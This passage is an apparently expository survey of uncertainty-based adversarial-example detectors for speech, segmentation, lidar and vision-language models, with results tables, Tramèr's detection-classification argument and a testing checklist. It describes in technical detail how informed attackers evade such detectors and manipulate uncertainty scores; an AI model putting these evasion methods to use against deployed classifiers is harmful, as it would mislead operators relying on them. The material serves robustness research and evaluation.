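The detector used one of four measures: predictive entropy, mutual information, variance, or the average KL divergence between each pass and the next. For entropy, Däubener and colleagues took the maximum over all time steps. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each measure on 1,000 harmless recordings and flagged any recording whose value was improbable under it. This one-class classifier can be trained without attacked recordings and can flag unusually low uncertainty as well as high.

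The table gives the ROC-AUC on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 attacked recordings. In each cell, the first value is for a perturbation limit of 0.05 and the second for 0.02.

| Network | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 / 0.997 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.455 / 0.461 | 0.892 / 0.624 |
| Dropout | 0.978 / 0.991 | 0.498 / 0.411 | 0.637 / 0.937 | 0.443 / 0.578 |
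| Bayesian | 0.988 / 0.998 | 0.794 / 0.462 | 0.667 / 0.489 | 0.777 / 0.448 |

The ensemble with mutual information scored highest at the larger limit (0.993), and the Bayesian network with entropy scored highest at the smaller one (0.998). However, the entropy of the ordinary network came within 0.004 of the best result in both cases, with a single pass. The measures of disagreement were unreliable, since mutual information was excellent for the ensemble but no better than guessing for dropout.

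Entropy detected attacks on speech well, although on images it often fell under attack. This may be because a targeted attack on speech has to control every time step, and one poorly controlled step is enough to raise the maximum entropy. Many attacks may also have only partly succeeded, leaving the network undecided. Word accuracy, measured against the attacker's chosen digits, was only 0.4 to 0.7 for the ensemble, dropout and Bayesian networks. Partial success cannot be the whole explanation, though, because this accuracy was much higher for the ordinary network, whose entropy detected the attacks just as well.

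Däubener and colleagues conclude that the three uncertainty-aware networks are also harder to attack. Their attacker computed each gradient from a single weight sample. This would normally underestimate how vulnerable the networks are, but in their preliminary tests, averaging over several samples made the attack weaker. They suspect this is because the decoder favours sequences consistent over time.

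### Larger speech recognisers

The digit recogniser was small, so the result might not hold for a full vocabulary. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested seven recognisers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin that output characters or pieces of words directly. It used only the probabilities from an ordinary forward pass, without dropout or ensembles.

For each time step they computed six numbers: the entropy, the highest, lowest and median token probability, and two measures of how much the distribution changes by the next step. Speech usually changes gradually, so abrupt changes might indicate an attack. They then took the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each number over the recording, which gave 24 possible scores. The mean of the median token probability worked best overall, which surprised them. Mean entropy was about as good, and the measures of change between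 steps were less effective.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for the best score, averaged over the seven recognisers.

| Attack | Goal | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | A chosen sentence | 0.989 |
| Psychoacoustic (noise hidden from human hearing) | A chosen sentence | 0.990 |
| Kenansville (removes some frequencies) | Any wrong transcript | 0.898 |
| PGD | Any wrong transcript | 0.866 |
| Genetic (uses no gradients) | Any wrong transcript | 0.597 |

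When the harmless recordings contained background noise, the value for the Carlini-Wagner attack fell only to 0.970. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, as expected if forcing a particular sentence creates the uncertainty. Pizarro and colleagues also note that the genetic attack changed relatively few words.

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of at most 1% while catching at least half of the attacks. For the targeted attacks, they met both targets on average, with an accuracy of 91.6%. For the untargeted attacks, the same rule produced an average false positive rate of 49%. Each test contained only 100 harmless recordings, too few to verify a rate of 1% with any precision.

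The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. Pizarro and colleagues also tested an attacker who did, and who moved the detector's score towards its average for harmless recordings. The detector's accuracy dropped to 45.4%, no better than guessing, but evading it required much louder noise. The average perturbation was 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the speech in the earlier attacks, depending on the recogniser, but only 5 to 18 decibels quieter in this one. Pizarro and colleagues therefore filtered each recording to remove noise and flagged those whose transcript changed, which restored accuracy to about 93%. The attack was not designed to survive the filter, so this figure does not cover an attacker who knows about both defences.

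### Segmentation of street scenes

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, also use a single forward pass. For each pixel they compute the entropy, one minus the highest class probability, and a measure based on the gap between the two highest probabilities. They average each of these over the image and also include the average probability of each class. The class averages could be useful on their own, since an attack that erases pedestrians should lower the average pedestrian probability.

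They compared four detectors built on these averages. One is a threshold on mean entropy, and two are outlier detectors that need only clean images. The fourth is a logistic regression trained on clean images and on images from one weak attack, a targeted version of BIM with pixel changes of at most 2 out of 255. They then tested it on other attacks.

The main result is the accuracy at the best of 40 thresholds. Logistic regression reached up to 100% on some attacks. On an attack that erased pedestrians from street scenes, it reached 96.89% with one network, although only about 15% of pixels were misclassified under that attack, compared with 6.84% on clean images.

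Untargeted BIM was harder to detect even though it changed far more of the prediction. It tended to merge the scene into a few large, confidently predicted regions, so the average uncertainty fell below that of clean images. This matches the earlier finding that image classifiers become more certain when an attack pushes an input well past the decision boundary. Maag and Fischer note that a detector could also treat unusually low uncertainty as a sign of attack, but it would then have to flag deviations in both directions.

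In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) extended the test to more attacks and to five segmentation networks, including two transformers. To test whether averaging discards useful information, they also gave the complete map of pixel entropies to a small convolutional network. This detector was often among the best but did not consistently beat logistic regression on the averages, which did best on the transformers. On one of the other segmentation networks, detectors fitted only to clean images beat both, so training on a single attack transferred poorly to the others. The transformers resisted the attacks better, but attacks on them were harder to detect, probably because they changed fewer pixels.

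The average accuracy over all attacks and networks was 89.36%. This is optimistic because it again uses the best threshold for each case, but it would still be poor for a vehicle. If the errors are split evenly between attacked and clean images, about 11% of clean images cause false alarms, or roughly one false alarm per second from a camera that takes ten images per second.

Both segmentation studies assume that the attacker has full access to the segmentation network but does not know about the detector. This assumption matters a great deal because the average entropy is a smooth function of the network's output, so an attacker who guesses that the operator monitors it can include it in the attack's objective.

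### Lidar and explosives: higher uncertainty without a detection rate

Two studies from 2025 show dropout uncertainty rising on selected examples, but neither measures how many attacks a detector would catch.

*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) studies lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker can spoof it by sending pulses that create false points. The paper's network divides a vehicle's surroundings into a grid and estimates the probability that the sensor can see each cell. Repeated dropout passes give a standard deviation for each cell, and the proposed detector flags cells where it exceeds a threshold set on harmless data.

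In the example maps, a network trained only on harmless data shows much higher uncertainty on scans with up to 150 false points added than on harmless scans. The attack also corrupted the network's estimate of what was visible, and the measured results cover this estimate rather than the uncertainty. Older geometric methods lost between 18% and 60% of their precision under attack, while networks trained on spoofed data lost almost none.

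Hallyburton and colleagues do not combine the results for individual cells into one alarm per scan, which a working detector would have to do. Their largest grid has 262,144 cells, so even with a false positive rate of 0.1% per cell, the detector would flag about 262 cells per harmless scan on average. The attacker placed points in clusters or scattered them widely, without trying to keep the uncertainty low. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker could evade simple filters for false points, but they did not test such an attacker against their detector.

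Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, classified simulated images of explosives lying on the ground, again assigning each image a single class (grenade, landmine, projectile or rocket). They put one dropout layer before the final layer of a pre-trained network, ran 100 passes, and used the variance as the score.

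Their evidence of detection comes from one photograph of a grenade. Its uncertainty was 0.222 when clean, 2.454 and 5.614 under two strengths of PGD, and between 0.278 and 0.555 under three strengths of FGSM. All five attacks changed the predicted class. But one harmless, noisy image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839. A threshold low enough to flag any of the FGSM images would also have flagged that image.

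The PGD scores probably come from the logits, because they are too large to be variances of probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.75 even when summed over four classes. With dropout just before the final layer, the variance of the logits grows with the size of the features, so an attack that pushes an image deep into a wrong class may raise it. The same attack would tend to lower the variance of the probabilities, as PGD did for LiBRe. The attacks on the grenade were standard and not adapted to the detector.

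### Language and vision-language models

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so one could pool the entropies of these distributions over a text, as in speech recognition. But a harmless text can often continue in many ways, so high entropy is common even without an attack. The prompt-injection screens in *PIDS-Bench* avoid this problem by using a trained classifier's probability instead of disagreement.

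For models that describe images in words, uncertainty can be measured by differences between captions instead of differences between dropout passes. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, used the diversity of a model's captions to predict when it would successfully decline to answer. They tested anomalous and ambiguous images, not adversarial ones, so they did not measure a detection rate for attacks. If all the captions come from one set of weights, their diversity is closer to the entropy of a single network than to disagreement between networks.

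In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured detection for models like CLIP, which convert images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. Such a model classifies an image by finding the most similar class description. The detector leaves the model's weights fixed and compares the image with a bank of general text prompts in seven categories, separate from the class descriptions. It repeats the comparison for three copies of the image altered by small shifts, mild blur or slight changes in contrast.

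The detector computes 43 numbers from these similarities. They describe how strongly the image matches each category, whether related prompts give similar values, how far the values are from those of clean images, and how much they change between the copies. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns the 43 numbers into one score. The change between copies is the closest equivalent to disagreement between passes, and measuring it accounts for much of the computation. The full detector takes 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, while a detector that uses only the highest class probability takes 6.

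When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 across three datasets, three image encoders and five attacks. When it was trained only on PGD, its ROC-AUC on the other four attacks ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. The highest class probability alone was much less consistent, ranging from 0.583 to 0.9998, but with one encoder on Tiny-ImageNet it beat the full detector on four of the five attacks.

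These attackers knew the model but ignored the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that optimised against the detector. Its ROC-AUC, averaged over three such attacks, was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Under the same procedure, four detectors based on distance or density scored at most 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and 0.752 on STL-10. Even under ordinary PGD, a reduced version of the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.947 but caught only 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

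## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A high detection rate against attackers who ignore the detector is weak evidence of security. Many altered versions of a photograph usually fool the classifier while staying within the permitted distance. An unaware attacker takes whichever one the search happens to reach, and its uncertainty is a side effect. An informed attacker searches for an image $x'$ that satisfies two conditions at once:

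$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x') \le \tau$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. A test with an unaware attacker finds one image that satisfies the first condition and records whether it also satisfies the second. Security depends on whether any image within reach satisfies both.

The difference can be large, as it was for LiBRe. Weak attacks can make a detector look better than it is, even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that examines the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It recognised 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but only 81% of those from their own stronger attack, while also flagging 28% of harmless images.

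If an informed attack succeeds, the detector is insecure, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is secure, because the attacker may have designed the attack badly.

### Dropout variance against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner's test of dropout variance shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The detector ran each image through the network 30 times, summed the variances of the class probabilities, and flagged the image if the sum exceeded 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, it also caught 75% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

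In their first informed attack, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class whose score rose with the variance, and searched for images that the combined system would assign to an ordinary wrong class. The detector still caught 60% of these images, which might have been reported as partial robustness if testing had stopped there.

The fault lay in the attack, which rarely found a good solution. The Carlini-Wagner attack balances distance against error with a constant $c$, which works only if the error term keeps roughly the same scale throughout the search. Logits keep a similar scale, but the variance is computed from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search.

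The second informed attack fixed several random dropout masks and searched for an image that all the resulting networks would assign to the target class. It left the variance out of the objective, because the variance will be low anyway if every dropout variant of the network predicts the same wrong class by a clear margin. The attack fooled the classifier and the detector at once in 98% of cases.

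The detector did force the attacker to change the images more. On MNIST, the mean $L_2$ distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible.

Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who had no access to the network's weights and instead attacked a substitute trained on different data. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images fooled the real system, and 98% did when the mean distortion rose by another 15%, to 4.23. Carlini and Wagner interpret this small difference as a success for the detector. An image that fools a network under almost any dropout mask must be nearly as general as one that fools a network the attacker has never seen, so full knowledge of the weights gave the attacker little advantage.

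For this reason they called dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for research. They added that such a detector might work if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples transferring between networks. No later evidence on ensembles suggests that training the networks separately is enough to prevent this transfer.

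The 98% success rate applies to an attacker who may change the image as much as necessary. If the size of the change had been capped somewhere between 2.05 and 3.68, the detector would have stopped some attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a cap based on what people can see would have stopped hardly any.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Feinman and colleagues' density estimate separately from the uncertainty measure, and did not test the two together. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate had already failed against attackers who did not know about it. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner defeated it by first fooling the classifier and then raising the image's density estimate to a normal level, with a mean distortion of 3.81. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender had used none of that 5%.

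### Low uncertainty on request

A year later, a different group attacked Gaussian process classifiers and explicitly required the adversarial examples to have low uncertainty. These classifiers predict a class from an input's similarity to the training examples and compute their uncertainty without random passes. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) had been fairly optimistic about such models in *How Wrong Am I?*, where they found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

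Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, changed the attacker's goal. They looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that made the classifier confidently wrong without making it more uncertain than before:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

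The search used a Gaussian process because its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, whereas a Bayesian network's uncertainty is too jagged. The tasks were small, each with two classes and 750 training examples: spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items.

The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The uncertainty condition barely increased the size of the changes the attacker needed. In the task of telling 3s from 8s, the average change was 0.029 without the condition and 0.030 with it, and for 1s and 9s it was 0.053 either way. One clothing task needed much larger changes, of 0.194.

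They then gave a Bayesian neural network the altered inputs. Accuracy fell, and the network's uncertainty was often low when it was wrong and sometimes high when it was right. With images made by the Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network, by contrast, the Bayesian network was generally more uncertain about those it misclassified. Grosse and colleagues concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar patterns of uncertainty and that such measures cannot serve as a defence. That is a broad conclusion to draw from five two-class tasks, but the experiment showed that an attacker can craft inputs with low uncertainty on one type of model and have that low uncertainty carry over to another.

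### Four Bayesian methods under attack

Feng and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of Bayesian detectors. Besides re-examining the cats-and-dogs experiment, they trained new networks with four methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC);
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- Bayes by Backprop;
- function-space variational inference (FSVI), which fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights.

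The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 tests did not include HMC because it was feasible only for a small network with about 100,000 parameters.

The attacker knew the whole model and could draw weight samples from it. At every step, the attack computed the gradient of the loss for the prediction averaged over ten weight samples. The limits on pixel changes were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are standard in robustness research. Ordinary PGD took 40 steps and aimed only to change the label. A second version, PGD+, then took another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty within the same limits.

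PGD reduced the accuracy of every Bayesian network to between 0.4% and 7%, about as low as for ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues again judged detection by selective accuracy, this time with predictive entropy as the score. They used equal numbers of clean and attacked images and averaged the result over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, rejecting images at random gives an average of 50%.

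They give 12.5% as the lowest possible average, for a detector that rejects all the clean images first, and 87.5% as the highest. These limits treat accuracy as a straight line. In fact, after such a detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, the accuracy on the rest is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$, and the average is

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr = 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.153$$

The true floor is therefore about 15.3%, and by the same reasoning the ceiling is about 84.7%. The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a separate test with images from another dataset.

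| Images | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
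| Fashion-MNIST | FSVI | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 15.2 |

Detection failed even under PGD, which does not take uncertainty into account. On CIFAR-10, all three methods rejected mostly clean images and kept the attacked ones, because the networks' uncertainty was lower on the attacked images. Detection looked far better under FGSM, but some FGSM values exceed the ceiling because the attack left many images correctly classified.

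HMC was an exception on MNIST, where it scored 63.2% and 60.2%, still rejecting attacked images somewhat more often than clean ones. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing, which is too strong for this case. The result agrees with Gal and Smith's view that better approximations to the posterior give better detection. But HMC fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST, and its accuracy on attacked MNIST digits was only 0.6%. Gal and Smith's network kept most of its labels under MIM, but their attack allowed smaller changes and computed each gradient from a single weight sample.

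For the last column, Feng and colleagues mixed familiar images with images from a different dataset, such as clothing among digits or house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. Any class the network assigns to these unfamiliar images is wrong, so the detector should reject them. Without an attack it did this well, with averages between 75% and 84%. The attacker then altered only the unfamiliar images, to lower their uncertainty. Most results dropped almost to the lowest possible score, which means the detector rejected nearly all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. HMC did better but was still slightly worse than random.

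The experiments did not include deep ensembles or ensembles of dropout networks. The detector used predictive entropy because Feng and colleagues saw no advantage in measuring disagreement with mutual information. An attack that brings the entropy close to zero does the same to mutual information, but the two scores could still rank the remaining images differently. Feng and colleagues also did not test detection at smaller limits, which they suggest for future work.

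### The claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust

These results contradict a line of research which holds that averaging over weights protects a network without special training. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) give the most developed theory in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Their robustness claim is about the predicted label. They agree with the critics about detection, and write that well-designed attacks easily fool detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty.

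The argument assumes a network that fits the data perfectly. Its loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, so the loss can only slope in directions that leave the manifold. The data do not determine that slope. For any slope $v$, there are infinitely wide networks that make the same predictions on the manifold but have slopes $v$ and $-v$ away from it. A Bayesian average that weights both equally would have zero slope, so a gradient-based attacker would have no direction to follow.

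Bortolussi and colleagues prove that this cancellation happens in Gaussian processes, which Bayesian networks approach as they become wider. The average prediction of a Gaussian process at $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points $x_i$. Suppose each similarity is a function $g$ of the dot product $x \cdot x_i$, and all the data lie in a flat subspace. For a direction $v$ at right angles to that subspace,

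$$v \cdot \nabla_x\, g(x \cdot x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

because $v \cdot x_i$ is zero for every training point. Every term of the sum is flat in that direction, and so is the average.

The theorem requires infinite width, a flat data manifold and the exact posterior, and it covers only attacks that use gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues state these limits, but argue that the cancellation should hold approximately in less ideal conditions. Also, a slope of zero at the original image does not keep the prediction constant as far away as the attacked image. Grosse and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on Gaussian processes, which the theory uses as its limiting case. Their data may not have met the theorem's conditions, so this is not a counterexample, but it suggests that the limiting case offers little protection in practice.

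After Feng and colleagues examined and corrected the published code, the experiments no longer seemed to support the theory. The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST digits before and after the correction.

| Method | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

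The program applied softmax twice, as Smith and Gal's had. The networks' logits were also so large that the computed gradient was exactly zero for a large share of the images. The attack therefore made no progress on those images, which looked like robustness.

The remaining fault is that the program averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, instead of averaging their predictions first and computing one loss. Suppose there are two classes, and two sampled networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The attack has already fooled the first network and still needs to fool the second. But the gradient of a network's log loss with respect to its logits is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so averaging the gradients gives the first network 99 times the weight of the second. With the loss of the averaged prediction,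 the weights are proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the same for both networks.

Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that the theorem applies to real networks, not the theorem itself. A revised version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper reports lower figures. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, PGD failed on 86.4% of MNIST digits with HMC, 50.8% with Bayes by Backprop and 33.4% with an ordinary network. However, the attack formula in that version still averages the gradients of separate losses, so the results may still understate what an attacker can do. In their own tests, with smaller limits on pixel changes, Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

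The revised paper also reports that Bayesian networks resisted an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network at nearby points instead of computing them directly. This result is useful evidence, but outputs that barely change between those points would hinder this attack too.

Some later work tries to build robustness into the model instead of relying on the averaging to provide it. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) changes the posterior to account for adversarial changes and proves bounds on the resulting error, mainly for linear models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks against a model of the attacker and includes PGD+ among its tests, though its only image dataset is MNIST. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which proposes a kind of Bayesian network that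 needs less computation, still uses FGSM, a weak test, to support its claim of robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Why strong detection would imply strong classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that one can build a robust classifier from any robust detector. A detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. The resulting classifier never rejects an image and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Detection is therefore closely linked to classifying attacked images correctly, although researchers turned to it partly because it seemed easier.

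Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of $x'$.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find an accepted image, since $x$ itself is accepted and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. Since the detector accepts $x'$, its label is also correct. The same reasoning applies in coding theory, where a code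 that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The second step requires searching all the images around $\hat{x}$, which is intractable for a deep network, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that the classifier is still informative because it needs no more training data than the detector. As far as anyone knows, the main limit on robust classifiers is data rather than computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is extending this to new images. The argument would no longer be convincing if extra computation at prediction time turned out to make classification much more robust.

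This gives readers a way to check claims about detectors. At the time, the best classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 79% against pixel changes of up to 4/255. A detector that claims 90% at 8/255 therefore claims as much as a classifier with 90% at 4/255, which would be a major breakthrough. To convert published results, Tramèr uses the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error})$$

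where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of attacks the detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and a clean error of 5% under $L_2$ changes of up to 4.0. These figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0, where the best known classifier managed 10%. Its designers had used an attack that took account of the detector, but probably not a strong enough one.

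For 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, the claimed detection rates implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The gap was smaller for Feinman and colleagues' detector, which implied a classifier with at least 43% robust accuracy at half the attack distance, where the best known classifier reached 36%. Feinman and colleagues had tested only fixed attacks and had not claimed to stop every attack, so the comparison shows only what would follow if their detection rates held against attackers who know the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that the dropout part of the detector fails against such attackers.

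The same calculation suggests caution about Malinin and Gales' best Prior Network. With pixel changes of up to 30/255, it missed 25% of informed attacks and flagged 25% of harmless images. If its clean error was about 8%, these results imply a classifier with at least 42% robust accuracy at 15/255. Tramèr lists 44% at 13/255 for the best classifier of 2021. The Prior Network result is therefore possible, but strong enough that it needs to be confirmed with other attacks.

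Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields an equally inefficient detector robust at $\epsilon$. A detector can thus be robust at twice the distance that a classifier can. Defences with mathematical guarantees roughly fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

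The argument requires a proper measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks that place a visible patch on an image. It also does not rule out detecting attackers who are unaware of the detector, or identifying an attacker from many submissions.

### A checklist for judging a test

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations overlap with those of Feng and colleagues, and most of the errors described here violate at least one of them. A reader can check a published test of an uncertainty detector against six points.

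1. The attack should average over the detector's randomness. A gradient from one dropout mask or one weight sample says little about the others. As Feng and colleagues recount, a Bayesian network that researchers had trained on adversarial examples in 2018 lost much of its reported robustness once an attacker averaged the gradients. Averaging is not always stronger, though. It weakened Däubener and colleagues' attack on speech, so a careful test tries both.

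2. The gradients should be informative. If many are zero, the attack has not really searched. A simple check is to raise the distance limit, because almost any classifier should fail when the attacker may change the image enough. If it does not, the tester can attack a version of the network with its randomness switched off and transfer the results. It is also worth checking that the attack applies softmax only once. In one certified method, correcting this and the averaging of gradients would reduce accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 40% to around 6%, by Feng and colleagues' estimate.

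3. The attack should aim to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, and the tester should try more than one way of combining these goals. The choice made the difference between 60% and almost no detection for dropout. For Feng and colleagues, attacking the label first and the uncertainty afterwards worked better than a weighted sum of the two.

4. The report should give the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, along with the size of the changes. Accuracy alone is ambiguous. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 60% could mean that the detector catches 20% of attacks without a single false alarm, or that it catches every attack but flags 80% of harmless images.

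5. The test should include more than MNIST. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's study seemed to work because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared.

6. The researchers should publish their code. For seven of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner could not obtain it even after asking, and had to rebuild the detectors themselves. The faults in the cats-and-dogs experiment and in the tests of inherent robustness came to light because those researchers had released theirs.

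## Attacks that change the uncertainty and leave the label alone

Once people or machines act on a detector's uncertainty score, an attacker can do harm by changing that score without changing the classifier's label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni et al., 2023) distinguishes two aims. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty of inputs that the classifier gets right. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a doctor, such an attack wastes the doctor's time on scans that need no second look. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty, which matters most for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If police rely on an automatic crowd count unless it is uncertain, the attack can make them trust a count that is far too low.

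### Why false alarms are easy to cause

If a detector uses predictive entropy, an attacker who can change an image's label can also make the image look suspicious while it is still classified correctly. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmless image $x$ into a misclassified image $x'$ within the distance limit. Fading from $x$ to $x'$ stays within the limit, and somewhere on the way the correct class ties with another class for the lead. At the tie, neither class can have a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. Just before the tie, the label is still correct and the entropy is already about that high, so any detector with a threshold below $\ln 2$ will flag the image.

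Moving an input toward a decision boundary is not guaranteed to raise mutual information, because all the passes could give the same tied class probabilities and so agree perfectly. In practice, though, disagreement between passes usually rises near a boundary too.

### Ruining the ranking without losing accuracy

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack that makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing any predicted label. They give the example of a company that lends only to applicants whom its model confidently expects to repay. A competitor could use the attack to steer the company towards bad loans, and checking the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

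They measured the average error rate among accepted images over all possible rejection rates. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, a random ranking gives an average of $e$. The worst ranking accepts all the wrong predictions first, and its average is

$$\int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1 - \ln e)$$

where $c$ is the share of images accepted. The table gives the averages in per cent for attackers with full access to the network. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns follow from each classifier's error rate.

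| Classifier of ImageNet photographs | No attack | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one network | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 24 | 58 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble of five | 6.4 | 15.5 | 52.3 | 22 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble of ten | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 | 22 | 56 |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.3 | 28 | 64 |
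| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 22 | 56 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 7.3 | 14.5 | 57.0 | 23 | 57 |

At the larger limit, the rankings were close to the worst possible. EfficientNet-B0 still classified 77.67% of the images correctly, but it misclassified almost all of the 20% it was most confident about. The smaller changes affected larger ensembles less. Dropout gave little protection, since MobileNetV2 without it scored 37.7% and 62.5% at the two limits.

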